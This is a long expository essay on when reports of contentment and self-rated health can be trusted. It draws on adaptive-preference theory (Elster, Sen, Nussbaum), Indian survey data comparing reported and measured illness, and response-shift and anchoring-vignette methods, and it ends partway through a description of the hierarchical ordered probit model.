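# When Contentment Can Be Trusted: Evidence on Adaptive Preferences, Hedonic Adaptation and the Disability Paradox

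## What reports of contentment measure

People who live with serious illness, disability, poverty or subordination often say that they are well or satisfied with their lives. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over how much such statements show. Three terms recur in the argument. *Hedonic adaptation* is the fading of the effect that a lasting change in circumstances has on a person's feelings or satisfaction. An *adaptive preference* is a want or valuation that a person forms or changes in response to limited options; calling a preference adaptive does not imply that it is mistaken. The *disability paradox* is the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect a poor one.

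A hypothetical woman rates her life 7 out of 10. A spinal injury leaves her unable to walk, and a few weeks later she gives a 4. Three years after the injury, she gives a 6. She may feel better, with less pain and fewer bad mornings. She may have taken up aims that the injury allows, such as training as a translator, and be doing well at them. Or her days may be no better than when she said 4, but she now uses the scale differently because she met people far worse off during months on a rehabilitation ward. She may also have stopped wanting what she cannot have. For example, she may once have hoped for a flat of her own, then decided that it would have been lonely anyway, and so stopped being disappointed.

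These would probably mix in a real patient, but the distinction still matters. If only her use of the numbers has changed, she is as badly off as she was when she said 4, and a doctor who cuts back her pain treatment because she now says 6 is making a mistake.

Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Her 7, 4 and 6 are ratings of *life satisfaction*, which is how a person judges their life overall, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 or 1 to 7. *Momentary affect* is how good or bad a person feels when asked, and researchers sample it repeatedly through the day. *Self-rated health* is a person's own rating of their general health, rather than a diagnosis or a physical test. The same person can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, point out that depression is widespread among older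 adults, who also report being highly satisfied with life. They would neither dismiss the satisfaction nor conclude that the depression does no damage.

### Forms of hedonic adaptation

Researchers use the word "adaptation" both for the return of measured well-being to its old level and for whatever brings the return about. Since 1971, when the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the phrase "hedonic treadmill", the usual model for the second has been the senses: people get used to wealth or unemployment much as the eye gets used to a dark room. Klausen and colleagues think that this model covers only a small part of what happens. They distinguish eight ways in which someone can keep or regain well-being when things go badly:

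1. becoming immune, so that a bad event no longer feels bad at all;
2. having bad experiences without registering them as bad, or without letting them affect one's overall well-being;
3. noticing the bad experience and shaking it off;
4. putting it in a larger perspective;
5. developing new preferences, values or mental habits that keep bad events from doing harm;
6. taking the condition into one's idea of who one is;
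7. preventing bad events, by behaving differently or rearranging one's surroundings;
8. having other people, or features of the environment, as a shield.

Only the first fits the sensory model, and even that one combines two processes that Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein had separated in 1999, a shift in the level a person experiences as neutral and a general dulling of response.

The last two do not directly change the person's attitudes. Klausen and colleagues interviewed people in care homes, and one resident said a mobility scooter had saved his life because he could now visit old friends in town. Gerontologists call this assimilative coping, in which the person keeps the goal and finds another way to reach it. In accommodative coping, the person adjusts or gives up the goal. The injured woman could reach her 6 either by getting a ramp and a wheelchair or by ceasing to care about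 going out.

Another resident told the interviewers that he was not dissatisfied with anything. He then admitted to some annoyance when people repeat a thing he has asked them to stop, but immediately took it back. Klausen and colleagues detect in his reply both a norm against complaining and an effort to remind himself that he is easygoing. It is unclear whether his annoyance had gone or he was only declining to mention it. They exclude "mere relabeling", a new habit of describing oneself as well off without any underlying change, from their eight forms. They suspect that pure cases are rare, since someone who keeps saying that things are fine will probably become less bothered by them.

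### Adaptive preferences in Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

Hedonic adaptation concerns how people feel about what they have, whereas the literature on adaptive preferences concerns what they want. That literature takes its central image from *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), in which the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by whether they satisfy people's wants. By that test, shutting the fox out of the vineyard causes no loss if he does not want the grapes. But he thinks them sour only because he believes he will never get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for shutting him out.

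Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person sees the limits on their options and deliberately shapes their wants to fit. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reports that Elster described the fox's change of mind as a "purely causal process" that happens without the agent's awareness. Drives cause this change, whereas the planner is guided by preferences about what to prefer. Elster also noted that the fox belittles what he cannot have, while a planner tends to value what is within reach more highly.

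Colburn agrees that there is a difference here but doubts that Elster located it. Planning has causes too, and hunger and sleepiness arise without any conscious decision, yet nobody distrusts them for that reason. Preferences about preferences can also be the source of the problem. Colburn takes an example from Marilyn Friedman of a wife who hates washing the dishes but whose upbringing has left her with a strong wish to have only obedient desires. Colburn instead asks whether a preference results from covert influence, meaning that its explanation is one the person necessarily cannot see. On that test, it matters a good deal whether the injured woman knows that she stopped wanting a flat because she could not get one.

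The economist Amartya Sen began with how well a person is doing, which Elster's definition leaves out. In *The Standard of Living*, lectures delivered in 1985, Sen described a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen grants that the man's happiness is worth having, but denies that he has a high standard of living, because happiness is not the only thing worth having. In a passage Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen explains that our sense of what is feasible shapes both "what we dare to desire" and which lacks cause us pain. People long deprived learn to want what seems possible and take pleasure in small mercies. Sen's evidence included comparisons of the illness people report with the illness they have.

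Sen also observes in the lectures that a person can say, without contradiction, that they still value something and have learnt to be happy without it. So the injured woman's return to contentment does not show that she has changed her mind about the flat, and she might still take it if someone offered it.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum tied the idea more closely to injustice. She argued that living under injustice can distort what people choose and even what they hope for, as can fear, habit and having learnt to expect little. One of her examples is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work. Jayamma did not protest because she thought that was how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They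 had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived. Afterwards they became much more discontented and began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Someone who judged the programme only by satisfaction might have recorded it as a failure.

Nussbaum rejects the view that all existing preferences count equally, which she calls subjective welfarism, and the opposite view, "platonism", that what people want has no bearing on what is good. She gives some weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not go back.

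These definitions do not pick out the same people. A fox with plenty of other fruit meets Elster's definition, but its preference is no cause for concern. Nussbaum's definition needs a standard of what people ought to have, and so does the one Serene Khader proposed in 2011, which Robeyns sets beside it. For Khader, an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions bad for that flourishing, and would not, we think, have arisen in good ones. Khader also lists mistakes an observer can make, such as treating an outside obstacle as a fact about the person's mind. For example, a woman who never applies for a job that no employer would give her may still want it. Another mistake is to take a trade-off for a deformed preference. Teschl and Comim (2005), in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, add that adaptation can be good as well as bad, and that the critique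 descending from Sen and Nussbaum took a narrow view of it. The neutral definition, a preference formed or changed in response to limited options, covers the fox, the character planner and Jayamma, and leaves open whether each one's preference is a problem.

### Three theories of well-being

A person's well-being is how well their life goes for them. A report tracks it if the report rises and falls with their well-being and, for comparisons between people, if those who give the same answer have the same level of well-being. Whether the woman's 6 meets these conditions depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

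For a hedonist, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, only duration and intensity count. On this view, the woman's report tracks her well-being if it matches how she has felt, and repeated samples of her feelings in the moment measure it better than a single overall rating does. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of delightful illusions. Many people think a life on the machine would lack something, though the encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism on that ground alone.

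On a desire theory, life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they know it or enjoy it. Versions of the theory can differ on whether lowering one's wants makes life go better. Suppose that the woman had ten wants of equal weight, with seven met before the injury and four just after it. If she replaces two lost aims with two she can achieve, six out of ten are met. If she instead drops three of the six frustrated wants, four out of seven are met, or 57 per cent, which also rounds to 6 on a ten-point scale. Dropping those wants counts as a gain if well-being depends on the share of wants satisfied, but not if it depends on the number, which remains four.

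Counting satisfied desires can also overstate how well a life is going. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, with a free supply always to hand. Taking it every day would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life without improving it. Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, but an orphan who grew up in a monastery may want to stay there because he has no conception of anything else. Some theorists therefore appeal to informed desires, the ones he would have if he knew the alternatives. This helps less than it seems to because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the view, a person must actually have a desire for its satisfaction to benefit them. On that view, giving the woman the flat she no longer wants would do her no good, even if she would have wanted it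 with full information.

Objective list theorists hold that some goods, commonly including health, freedom, knowledge and friendship, improve a person's life whether or not the person wants them. The usual objection is that this view is élitist, because its proponents may tell people that something is good for them even though they neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

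Suppose that three years after the injury the woman's momentary affect has returned to its earlier level, and she no longer wishes to live alone or travel. She is housebound because her building has stairs and no lift. A hedonist would say that she has recovered, and that her rating of 6 is a little low. A list theorist who counts health and freedom as parts of well-being would say that she has lost two large goods and is still without them. On that view she has suffered a *masked harm*, a loss of well-being that a person's report of contentment fails to show. A list theorist who also counts happiness would agree that she has regained her happiness, but not that her well-being has fully recovered. Neither list theorist has to regard the paralysis itself as the harm, since the lack of a lift may account for more of it.

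Critics who cite Sen's contented poor often conflate two complaints, which Van der Deijl (2017) separates in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*. The axiological complaint, which is about value, is that these people really are happy but their lives are going badly, so happiness is not the same as well-being. The epistemic complaint is that they report happiness they do not have. Sen's writings contain support for both. Van der Deijl doubts that overwork, illness and bereavement leave many people as happy as the axiological complaint requires. He also thinks this complaint begs the question, because a reader who already identifies well-being with happiness has no reason to share the intuition behind it. He seems right about who will be persuaded, but the hedonist's confidence that the contented poor lack nothing depends just as much on a prior commitment. The epistemic complaint needs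 no such commitment, because it applies on any theory where people can misjudge their own state.

Reports of contentment can be wrong in two ways. In a content error, a person leaves something out of the judgement, as when someone under constant stress fails to notice it. In a scale error, the person perceives their state correctly but rates it wrongly. Van der Deijl, who is about 1.80 metres tall, expects a Filipino to consider him tall, but he is rather small by Dutch standards. What people mean by "very satisfied" varies in the same way. So even if well-being were only life satisfaction, two people who both call themselves very satisfied could differ in how satisfied they are.

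### The model R = h(W)

Blanchflower and Oswald (2004), in *Well-being over time in Britain and the USA*, modelled a person's answer to a well-being question as r = h(u(y, z, t)) + e. Here u is true well-being, which only the person can observe, y is income, z is a set of personal characteristics and t is time. The function h turns well-being into an answer, and e is error. Because a questionnaire offers only a few answers, h rises in steps, so a small gain in well-being may not change the answer. Blanchflower and Oswald put differences in how people use the words ("your 'two' may be my 'three'") into the error term. This works when the differences are random, because they average out over a large group, but fails when everyone in one group has adapted and nobody in the other has.

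A simpler version keeps those differences in view:

R = h(W), where W depends on C, A and S.

R is the report and W is well-being. C stands for circumstances, A for the person's aims, and S for their *reference standards*, the levels of health, income or treatment against which they judge their own. h is how the person uses the scale. Theories of well-being differ on how far W depends on C, A and S. On a strict list theory, W depends almost entirely on C, while on a desire theory it depends as much on A as on C.

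A change in h alone can produce the woman's entire recovery. Suppose she divides her well-being by that of the best life she thinks possible for herself, then multiplies by ten. Just after the injury, her well-being is 4 and the best life she thinks possible is a 10, so she answers 4. If three years later her well-being is still 4 but the best life she thinks possible has fallen to 6.7, she answers 6. This is *recalibration*, one part of what health researchers call response shift.

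| Process | Term that changes | Well-being as feeling | Well-being as satisfied desire | Well-being as a list of goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling recovers though C, A and S stay the same | W | Real gain | Gain if she wanted to feel better | Gain on one item, if happiness is listed |
| New aims, which she meets | A | Gain if she enjoys them | Real gain | Gain if the aims are worth something |
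| New use of the scale | h | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Lowered wants | A | Gain if the disappointment fades too | Depends on share or number | No gain in the goods she gave up |
| A lift in the building | C | Gain if her days improve | Gain if she wants to go out | Real gain |
| Illness that she does not notice | C | No loss until it hurts | Loss if she wants to be healthy | Masked harm |
| Outsiders expect her to be miserable | None | Their guess about W is wrong | Their guess is wrong | Their guess may be right |

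The notation does not fit the unnoticed illness well. On an objective list theory, the illness lowers well-being (W) but leaves the report (R) unchanged, because people apply the reporting function h to their well-being as they perceive it. Van der Deijl calls this a content error.

Reference standards are also awkward because they can change h, W or both. Van der Deijl borrows a thought experiment from the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet. Europe stagnates for a century, while in North America income per head multiplies by ten and life expectancy doubles. Europeans would surely rate their lives lower than they do now, even though their own circumstances would be no worse. He treats this as a change in the standard behind the number, which places it in h. But some of those Europeans would presumably be envious or feel that their lives were short, in which case W has fallen too.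 Similarly, seeing people worse off may have changed what a 6 means to the woman on the rehabilitation ward, or it may have made her glad of what she has.

Blanchflower and Oswald list evidence that answers about happiness are more than noise. The answers correlate with the assessments of friends and spouses, with genuine smiles, and with heart-rate and blood-pressure responses to stress. Van der Deijl replies that a person's mistaken estimate of their happiness would correlate with such things too, so the correlations cannot show how far off the estimate is. He is probably right about a gap that has always been there, but a change in h is easier to detect. If the woman's state is the same as when she said 4 and only her answer has changed, her stress responses should also be about the same as they were then, and her husband should still rate her a 4 unless he has recalibrated along with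 her.

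## Illness that deprived people do not report

A person's report can differ from their well-being in several ways, and unnoticed illness is the easiest to check because a doctor can examine the person. Sen relied heavily on this kind of case. If people with untreated disease say their health is fine, anyone who believes them will leave the disease untreated.

### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

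Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasted an "internal" view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, with an "external" view, based on what doctors and pathologists observe. Anthropologists had criticised the external view as distant and insensitive, and Sen agreed that a good practitioner would want both views. But he thought comparing populations by self-reported illness could be badly misleading.

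Sen's main example came from the states of India. Kerala, in the south, had India's highest literacy and longest life expectancy, about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, in the north, had short lives, poor schools and poor medical services, and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Sen also included the United States, where people reported the same diseases even more often than Keralites did. Ranking the three places' health by these reports would put Bihar first and the United States last.

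Sen, quoted in *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017), attributes the reversal to schooling and medical care, which teach people to recognise illness. Where a treatable condition is common and goes untreated, people may think it is natural. In a lecture ten years earlier, he said that regular use of medical services both reduces a person's illness and makes them more aware of it. A new clinic could therefore improve a district's health even as residents report more illness in surveys. Sen made an exception for headaches, nausea and dizziness. Feeling unwell is part of those ailments, so a doctor can hardly overrule a patient who reports them.

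The ranking of the states by reported illness has persisted. Srinivasan and colleagues reviewed the rounds of the National Sample Survey, a government household survey that has collected data on illness since 1953. Kerala reported the most illness in 1973–74, when its rural rate of new illness was almost twice the national average, and again in 2014. Rural Bihar was among the five lowest of 16 large states both times. The gap between Kerala and India as a whole has also widened. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* gives 112 reports of illness per 1,000 people in Kerala in 1995, against 56 nationally, and 294 against 79 in 2018.

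Changes over time are harder to interpret than the ranking. In the 1950s, interviewers counted people as ill only if they had spent at least a day in bed, on a sick diet or unable to do their usual work. In later rounds, they counted any departure from well-being that the person felt. The survey office attributed part of the rise in reported illness after 1995 to growing health awareness. Srinivasan and colleagues object that the 1995–96 round ran for a full year, while those of 2004 and 2014 ran only from January to June, so the season may explain some of the rise. Reported illness then fell nationally by a quarter between 2014 and 2018, faster than disease usually recedes.

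Vague questions cannot be the whole explanation, though. A 1961 official report that used the stricter definition found much higher rates of illness in Canada, Denmark, and England and Wales than in India, although recall periods differed.

Kerala might also have more illness to report. Its people live longer and have fewer children, so a larger share of them are old, and old people have more chronic disease. Dilip's *Understanding levels of morbidity and hospitalization in Kerala, India* (2002), a study of 24,401 Keralites, found that people over 60 had more than four times young adults' odds of reporting an ailment. It also found more reported illness in the developed south of the state than in the north, and more among the richest households than the poorest. Dilip suspected that easier access to care made these differences partly artificial. But more diagnosis is an alternative to Sen's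 explanation only if the extra diagnoses are wrong, because correct diagnoses are part of the process Sen described.

Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted the 2014 figures for age, sex, schooling, spending, religion, caste and who answered the questions. After this adjustment, the odds of reporting a recent ailment in Bihar were still only 0.315 times those in Kerala. Age may still account for some of the difference, because their model treated everyone from 6 to 61 as one age group.

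They also looked at how long reported illnesses lasted. If people in Bihar mention an illness only once it is serious, the illnesses they report should last longer than those reported elsewhere. The simple averages fit this, with Bihar and other poor northern states near the top and Kerala near the bottom. But in the regression on the same survey, which adjusts for personal characteristics and for whether the illness was continuing, Kerala has the longest durations. Neither result is strong evidence on whether people in Bihar leave out milder illnesses.

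### The widows of 1944

Sen had an older and starker example, which Nussbaum recounts. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine had struck Bengal. By her figures, 45.6 per cent of widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective of the two answers. Widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care, so Sen took the figures to show that quiet acceptance of deprivation reduces the dissatisfaction people express.

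The evidence behind this famous example is rather thin. These widows are presumed to have been in poor health because Indian widows generally were. More recent data give that presumption some support. In the first full wave of the Longitudinal Ageing Study in India, in 2017–18, widows aged 45 and over were more likely than widowers to have several diseases at once and to have functional disabilities. But widowers remarry more often than widows, as Jensen notes in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*. Poverty or bad health may have kept the men who were still widowers in 1944 from finding another wife, in which case the survey compared widows in general with the least fortunate widowers.

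Mortality data do not show that widows are uniformly worse off than widowers either. *Widow and Widower Mortality in India* reports that, between the ages of 25 and 59, widowhood is associated with a slightly smaller increase in the risk of death for women than for men, compared with married people of the same sex. That result comes from this century and may not hold for Bengal in the 1940s. The famine itself probably does not explain the widowers' complaints, since Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, found that men's share of the deaths in 1943 was much the same as in normal times.

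All this might shrink the gap, but it is hard to believe that it could produce 45.6 against 2.5. Something was probably odd about the answers, though it is much less clear that it was acceptance. Course notes from Pomona College, which trace the figures to a 1984 essay by Sen, raise the possibility that the women had other priorities and were not mistaken about their own needs. Sen discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer it for her family. He denies that this makes her own welfare meaningless, because undernourishment harms her whether or not she has a view on it. But it does affect what her answer means. A widow who was ashamed to complain, one who thought that aches came with widowhood and one who answered for the household could all have told the interviewer that they were well.

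### Schooling and reported illness among individuals

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), Subramanian and colleagues tested Sen's explanation with data on individuals. They reasoned that if disadvantaged people fail to notice illness, better-off people should report at least as much of it. But in three national surveys from 1995 to 2004, disadvantaged people reported more. According to a summary by Srinivasan and colleagues, people with no formal education had 1.49 times the odds of reporting any illness, and about 2.5 times the odds of saying they had been sick in the past 15 days, compared with people who had more than a secondary education. If 10 in every 100 of the most educated people reported sickness, an odds ratio of 2.5 would mean that about 22 in every 100 of the uneducated did.

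This counts against the strongest reading of Sen, on which deprivation silences people so much that the sickest generally report the least illness, but it does not show that deprived people's reports are accurate. Suppose that 30 out of 100 schooled people have a disease and 24 of them notice and report it, while 60 out of 100 unschooled people have it and 30 notice and report it. Half of the cases among the unschooled go unreported, compared with a fifth among the schooled. The unschooled therefore report only 25% more illness even though they have twice as much. Finding out whether deprived people under-report requires measuring the disease itself.

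A pattern among individuals can also be the reverse of the pattern among states, and both can be real. Imagine two states with 100 adults each. In the first, 80 adults went to school and 24 of them (30 per cent) report an illness, compared with 8 of the 20 who did not (40 per cent). In the second, 40 adults went to school and 4 of them (10 per cent) report an illness, compared with 9 of the 60 who did not (15 per cent). Unschooled people report illness at a higher rate in both states, but the state with more schooling has 32 reports and the other has 13. People's own schooling cannot explain that difference. Something about living in the first state must explain it, which could be clinics, doctors who tell patients what is wrong with them, or more disease.

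The 2014 survey of 333,104 people contains both patterns. People with the most education had 41 per cent lower odds of reporting a recent ailment than people with none, which agrees with Subramanian and colleagues. But the richest fifth of people, by spending, were about two percentage points more likely to report an ailment than the poorest fifth, and the large gap between Bihar and Kerala remained in the same regression. Srinivasan and colleagues tentatively conclude that people of lower status report more illness, which fits their result for education but not their results for spending or for the states. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* also notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness, even though mortality is higher among the poor.

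Illness also goes unreported when relatives answer for each other. The head of the household usually answered for everyone in it, and people who answered for themselves had 1.68 times the odds of reporting an ailment. A man may not know that his mother's knees hurt, or may not think it worth mentioning. If he leaves out her pain, a researcher cannot tell from the data whether she has come to accept it.

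### Reports against blood-pressure and lung tests

*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares people's reports of disease with their own test results. The data come from the 2010 pilot of the Longitudinal Ageing Study in India, which covered parts of Punjab, Rajasthan, Kerala and Karnataka. The sample is the 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 who completed the physical measurements module. Interviewers asked whether any health professional had ever told them that they had high blood pressure or hypertension. They asked the same about chronic lung disease "such as chronic bronchitis or emphysema".

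Survey staff then took each person's blood pressure three times. Onur and Velamuri counted an average above 140 systolic or 90 diastolic as hypertension. People also blew into a spirometer, and forcing out less than 70 per cent of their total exhaled air in the first second counted as obstructive lung disease.

About 43 per cent of the sample had high blood pressure, but only 17 per cent reported a diagnosis. For lung disease the figures were 43 and 4 per cent. A *false negative* in this study is someone who tests positive for a disease and reports not having it. That was so for 77 per cent of the people with high blood pressure and 96 per cent of those with obstructed lungs. For blood pressure, the rates give roughly this picture of 100 people:

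| | Reports a diagnosis | Reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure on the test | 10 | 33 | 43 |
| Normal blood pressure on the test | 7 | 50 | 57 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The 33 are false negatives and the 7 are false positives, although some of the 7 may have been correctly diagnosed and be taking tablets that work.

The table also shows how much damage such errors do to research. Suppose that hypertension really lowers life satisfaction by one point, and a researcher who has only the self-reports compares the two columns. Of the 17 people who report a diagnosis, 10 have high blood pressure, or 59 per cent. Of the 83 who report none, 33 have it, or 40 per cent. The groups differ by only 19 percentage points in actual hypertension, so their average satisfaction will differ by about 0.19 of a point, and the researcher will miss 81 per cent of the effect. (This assumes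 that the diagnosis itself does not upset people.)

Onur and Velamuri call this loss attenuation bias and estimate it at 83 per cent for hypertension and 87 per cent for lung disease. If T is the test result, D the reported diagnosis and u = D − T the error, the share of the effect that is lost is cov(u, D)/var(D). A study could therefore find that illness has little effect on life satisfaction because it has poor information about who is ill, and a reader could easily mistake this for adaptation.

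The differences between the four states come close to a direct test of Sen's claim:

| State | High blood pressure on the test | Reports a diagnosis | False negatives among those with high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 54% | 20% | 75% |
| Rajasthan | 47% | 3% | 94% |
| Karnataka | 41% | 16% | 74% |
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |

The pilot did not include Bihar, but it did include Rajasthan, another poor northern state where people report little illness. Keralites reported hypertension eleven times as often as people in Rajasthan, but tests found less of it in Kerala. This is the reversal Sen described, here with the disease measured as well as reported. Differences in age or in the amount of chronic disease cannot explain it, because they would have shown up in the tests.

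Kerala's reported and measured rates of high blood pressure match only because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so comparing the averages would not reveal them. More than half of the Keralites with high blood pressure reported no diagnosis, while 28 per cent of those with normal readings did report one. The same thing happened across the whole sample when Onur and Velamuri raised the threshold to 160 over 100. The share with hypertension dropped to 17 per cent, equal to the share who reported it, but 76 per cent of the people above the new threshold still reported no diagnosis.

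The lung results are less reliable. Only 577 people had valid tests, 88 of them in Punjab, and a low ratio on one day does not establish that someone has bronchitis or emphysema. Onur and Velamuri note that earlier studies in Ontario and India found slightly less lung disease through testing than through self-reports, and they urge caution about their own figure.

People in rich countries also under-report illness. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so people anywhere can have it for years without knowing. Onur and Velamuri cite an English study that estimated the attenuation bias for high blood pressure at 68 per cent, and an Ontario study that estimated it at 36 per cent. The Ontario study covered 13 diseases, and more than half of the people with each disease failed to report it. Better access to doctors seems to reduce under-reporting but not eliminate it.

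Within the Indian sample, literate people with high blood pressure were about seven percentage points less likely to be false negatives. People with indoor plumbing or cleaner cooking fuel were also less likely to be false negatives, as were overweight people, who may see doctors more often. Years of schooling and household spending made no clear difference, though an earlier Indian study by Vellakkal and colleagues found significant under-reporting among poorer and less educated groups. Women were, if anything, slightly better than men at reporting their hypertension, contrary to what one would expect from the 1944 survey.

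Most of this underreporting looks like missing information. The interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever told the person about the disease, so people who had never been told answered truthfully when they said no. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure doesn't know they have it. They haven't come to accept the condition or to value health less, and a blood pressure test would probably change both their answer and what they wanted to do about it. This is a content error, not a scale error. It also differs from adaptation to a low income, because people usually know that they are poor.

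Lung disease is a little harder to classify, because it does cause symptoms. A man of 60 who gets out of breath on the stairs may make a factual mistake and blame a passing infection. Or he may think that everyone his age is breathless, which affects the standard he judges himself by and is closer to what Sen meant by a natural state of being. Researchers cannot tell these two explanations apart by asking about past diagnoses.

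### General self-ratings and the risk of death

People report their health much more accurately when asked how healthy they are in general than when asked about diseases. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that self-rated health improved predictions of death in the great majority of studies. People can notice without a diagnosis that they tire more easily than they did last year, and a general rating can reflect early symptoms of a disease not yet diagnosed, as well as whether their health is improving or declining.

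The 2014 survey supports this. Among people aged 60 and over, those confined to bed, home or a wheelchair had eleven times the odds of rating their current health as poor. The ranking of the states is also less strange on these ratings. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that older people in Bihar had 0.72 times the odds of similar people in Kerala of rating their health as poor, whereas the figure for reporting recent ailments, at all ages, was 0.315. Older people in Tamil Nadu, a richer southern state with a lot of reported illness, had much lower odds of a poor rating than those in Bihar. Kerala still ranks worst, so general ratings do not remove the puzzle. But people in Bihar do not seem to believe that they are in especially good health. They report few ailments, yet a fair number of older people there rate their overall health as poor.

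People's ratings of their general health can be a weak guide to specific measurements. Onur and Velamuri describe a study by Cramm and colleagues that used the same pilot data and found correlations of at most 0.14 between self-rated health and lung function or grip strength. Respondents tended to rate themselves as healthier than the tests indicated.

Expectations also affect how people report their health. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used the 1995–96 round to compare how groups of older people rated their health, after accounting for more objective indicators of disability and illness. Region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health.

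People's ratings of their own health can predict death well and still mislead when used to compare places. Suppose that in each of two districts, people who call their health poor die at twice the rate of neighbours who call it good, so a doctor in either district has good reason to take the answer seriously. If people in one district say "poor" once they can no longer walk to the market, and people in the other say it only when they cannot get out of bed, the second district may still have fewer poor ratings and more deaths. Researchers can detect such differences in the cut-off between answers by using anchoring vignettes, descriptions of fictional people whose health every respondent rates.

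## When people change how they use the answer scale

One person's cut-off between two answers can also change over time. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe someone who rates their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The person then gets renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, and learns how bad pain can be. Their back hurts as much as before, but they now rate it 3.

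Health researchers call this a *response shift*, a change in people's self-reports caused by new internal standards, new priorities or a new understanding of what they are rating. The term goes back to 1979, when Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but told interviewers that the programme had been good for them. Howard attributed the higher ratings to a change in their standard for dogmatism.

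### Recalibration, new priorities and new concepts

In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz divided response shift into three parts. In *recalibration*, a person gives the same state a different number, as the back-pain patient did. In *reprioritization*, the parts of a good life change in importance, as when friendships come to matter more than physical functioning after a disabling car accident. In *reconceptualization*, the person changes their mind about what the question covers. For example, someone who has been through a depression may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health, when they used to think of it as physical.

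Recalibration is the only one of the three that is plainly a measurement error. Suppose the woman with the spinal injury scores her physical functioning 1 and her friendships 7, and her overall rating is a weighted average. If she weights them equally, she gives a 4. If friendships come to matter five times as much to her as physical functioning, she gives a 6, although neither part of her life has changed. A desire theorist can say that her life is going better, because she now has more of what she cares about most. A list theorist who gives the two goods fixed, equal weights would say that she is still at 4, and a hedonist would ask whether her days feel any better. But if she says 6 only because the numbers now mean something different to her, all three theorists would agree that she has gained nothing.

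A change in a person's concept of mental health is harder to judge. Someone who now counts exhaustion as part of it may rate their mental health lower than before without having got any worse, so subtracting one answer from the other would mislead. Both answers may still be right under the concept the person held at the time, and the later concept may be the better one.

Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, proposed dropping the term because it lumps sources of error, such as recalibration, together with true causes of change in quality of life. Vanier and colleagues keep the term but narrow it to cases where the change in a score is not fully explained by change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Sprangers and Schwartz's three parts are ways this can happen. So if new priorities really improve someone's quality of life and the score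 rises to match, there has been no response shift. This definition is tidier, but researchers must still decide what quality of life is before they can say whether a score has diverged from it.

Patients describe these processes. *Response shifting* (2026), a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, links recalibration to patients' comparisons with their own earlier health or with people in poorer health, and to their expectations of how well they should be. New priorities and new concepts often occurred together. Researchers in all 14 studies inferred that response shift had occurred, but in ten they noted possible alternative explanations.

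### The cut-point model

Statisticians usually represent scale use with thresholds. A person has a true level of health H, which nobody else can observe, and a set of thresholds t₁, t₂ and so on. On a scale with three answers, the person says "poor" if H is below t₁, "fair" if it is between t₁ and t₂, and "good" if it is above t₂.

Suppose two neighbours, Meena and Ravi, both have health of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Both call health below 30 "poor". Meena calls it "good" from 50 upwards and Ravi only from 60 upwards, so she says her health is good and he says his is fair. A researcher who has only their answers will conclude that Meena is healthier.

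An anchoring vignette gives researchers a common reference point for comparing people's answers. Suppose two neighbours, Meena and Ravi, read about a man who can walk 200 metres without help but gets breathless, and rate his health as if it were their own. Meena calls both her own health and the man's good, while Ravi calls both his own and the man's fair. Because each gave the man the same rating as themselves, the researcher ranks their health as equal. A third neighbour who calls her own health good and the man's fair ranks above both.

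One vignette makes for a crude correction, since Meena would also have tied with the man if her health had been 90. Surveys therefore use several vignettes per topic and a statistical model that King and colleagues introduced in 2004, the hierarchical ordered probit. It has three parts:

- each vignette j has a fixed level of health, aⱼ, which respondents perceive with random error;
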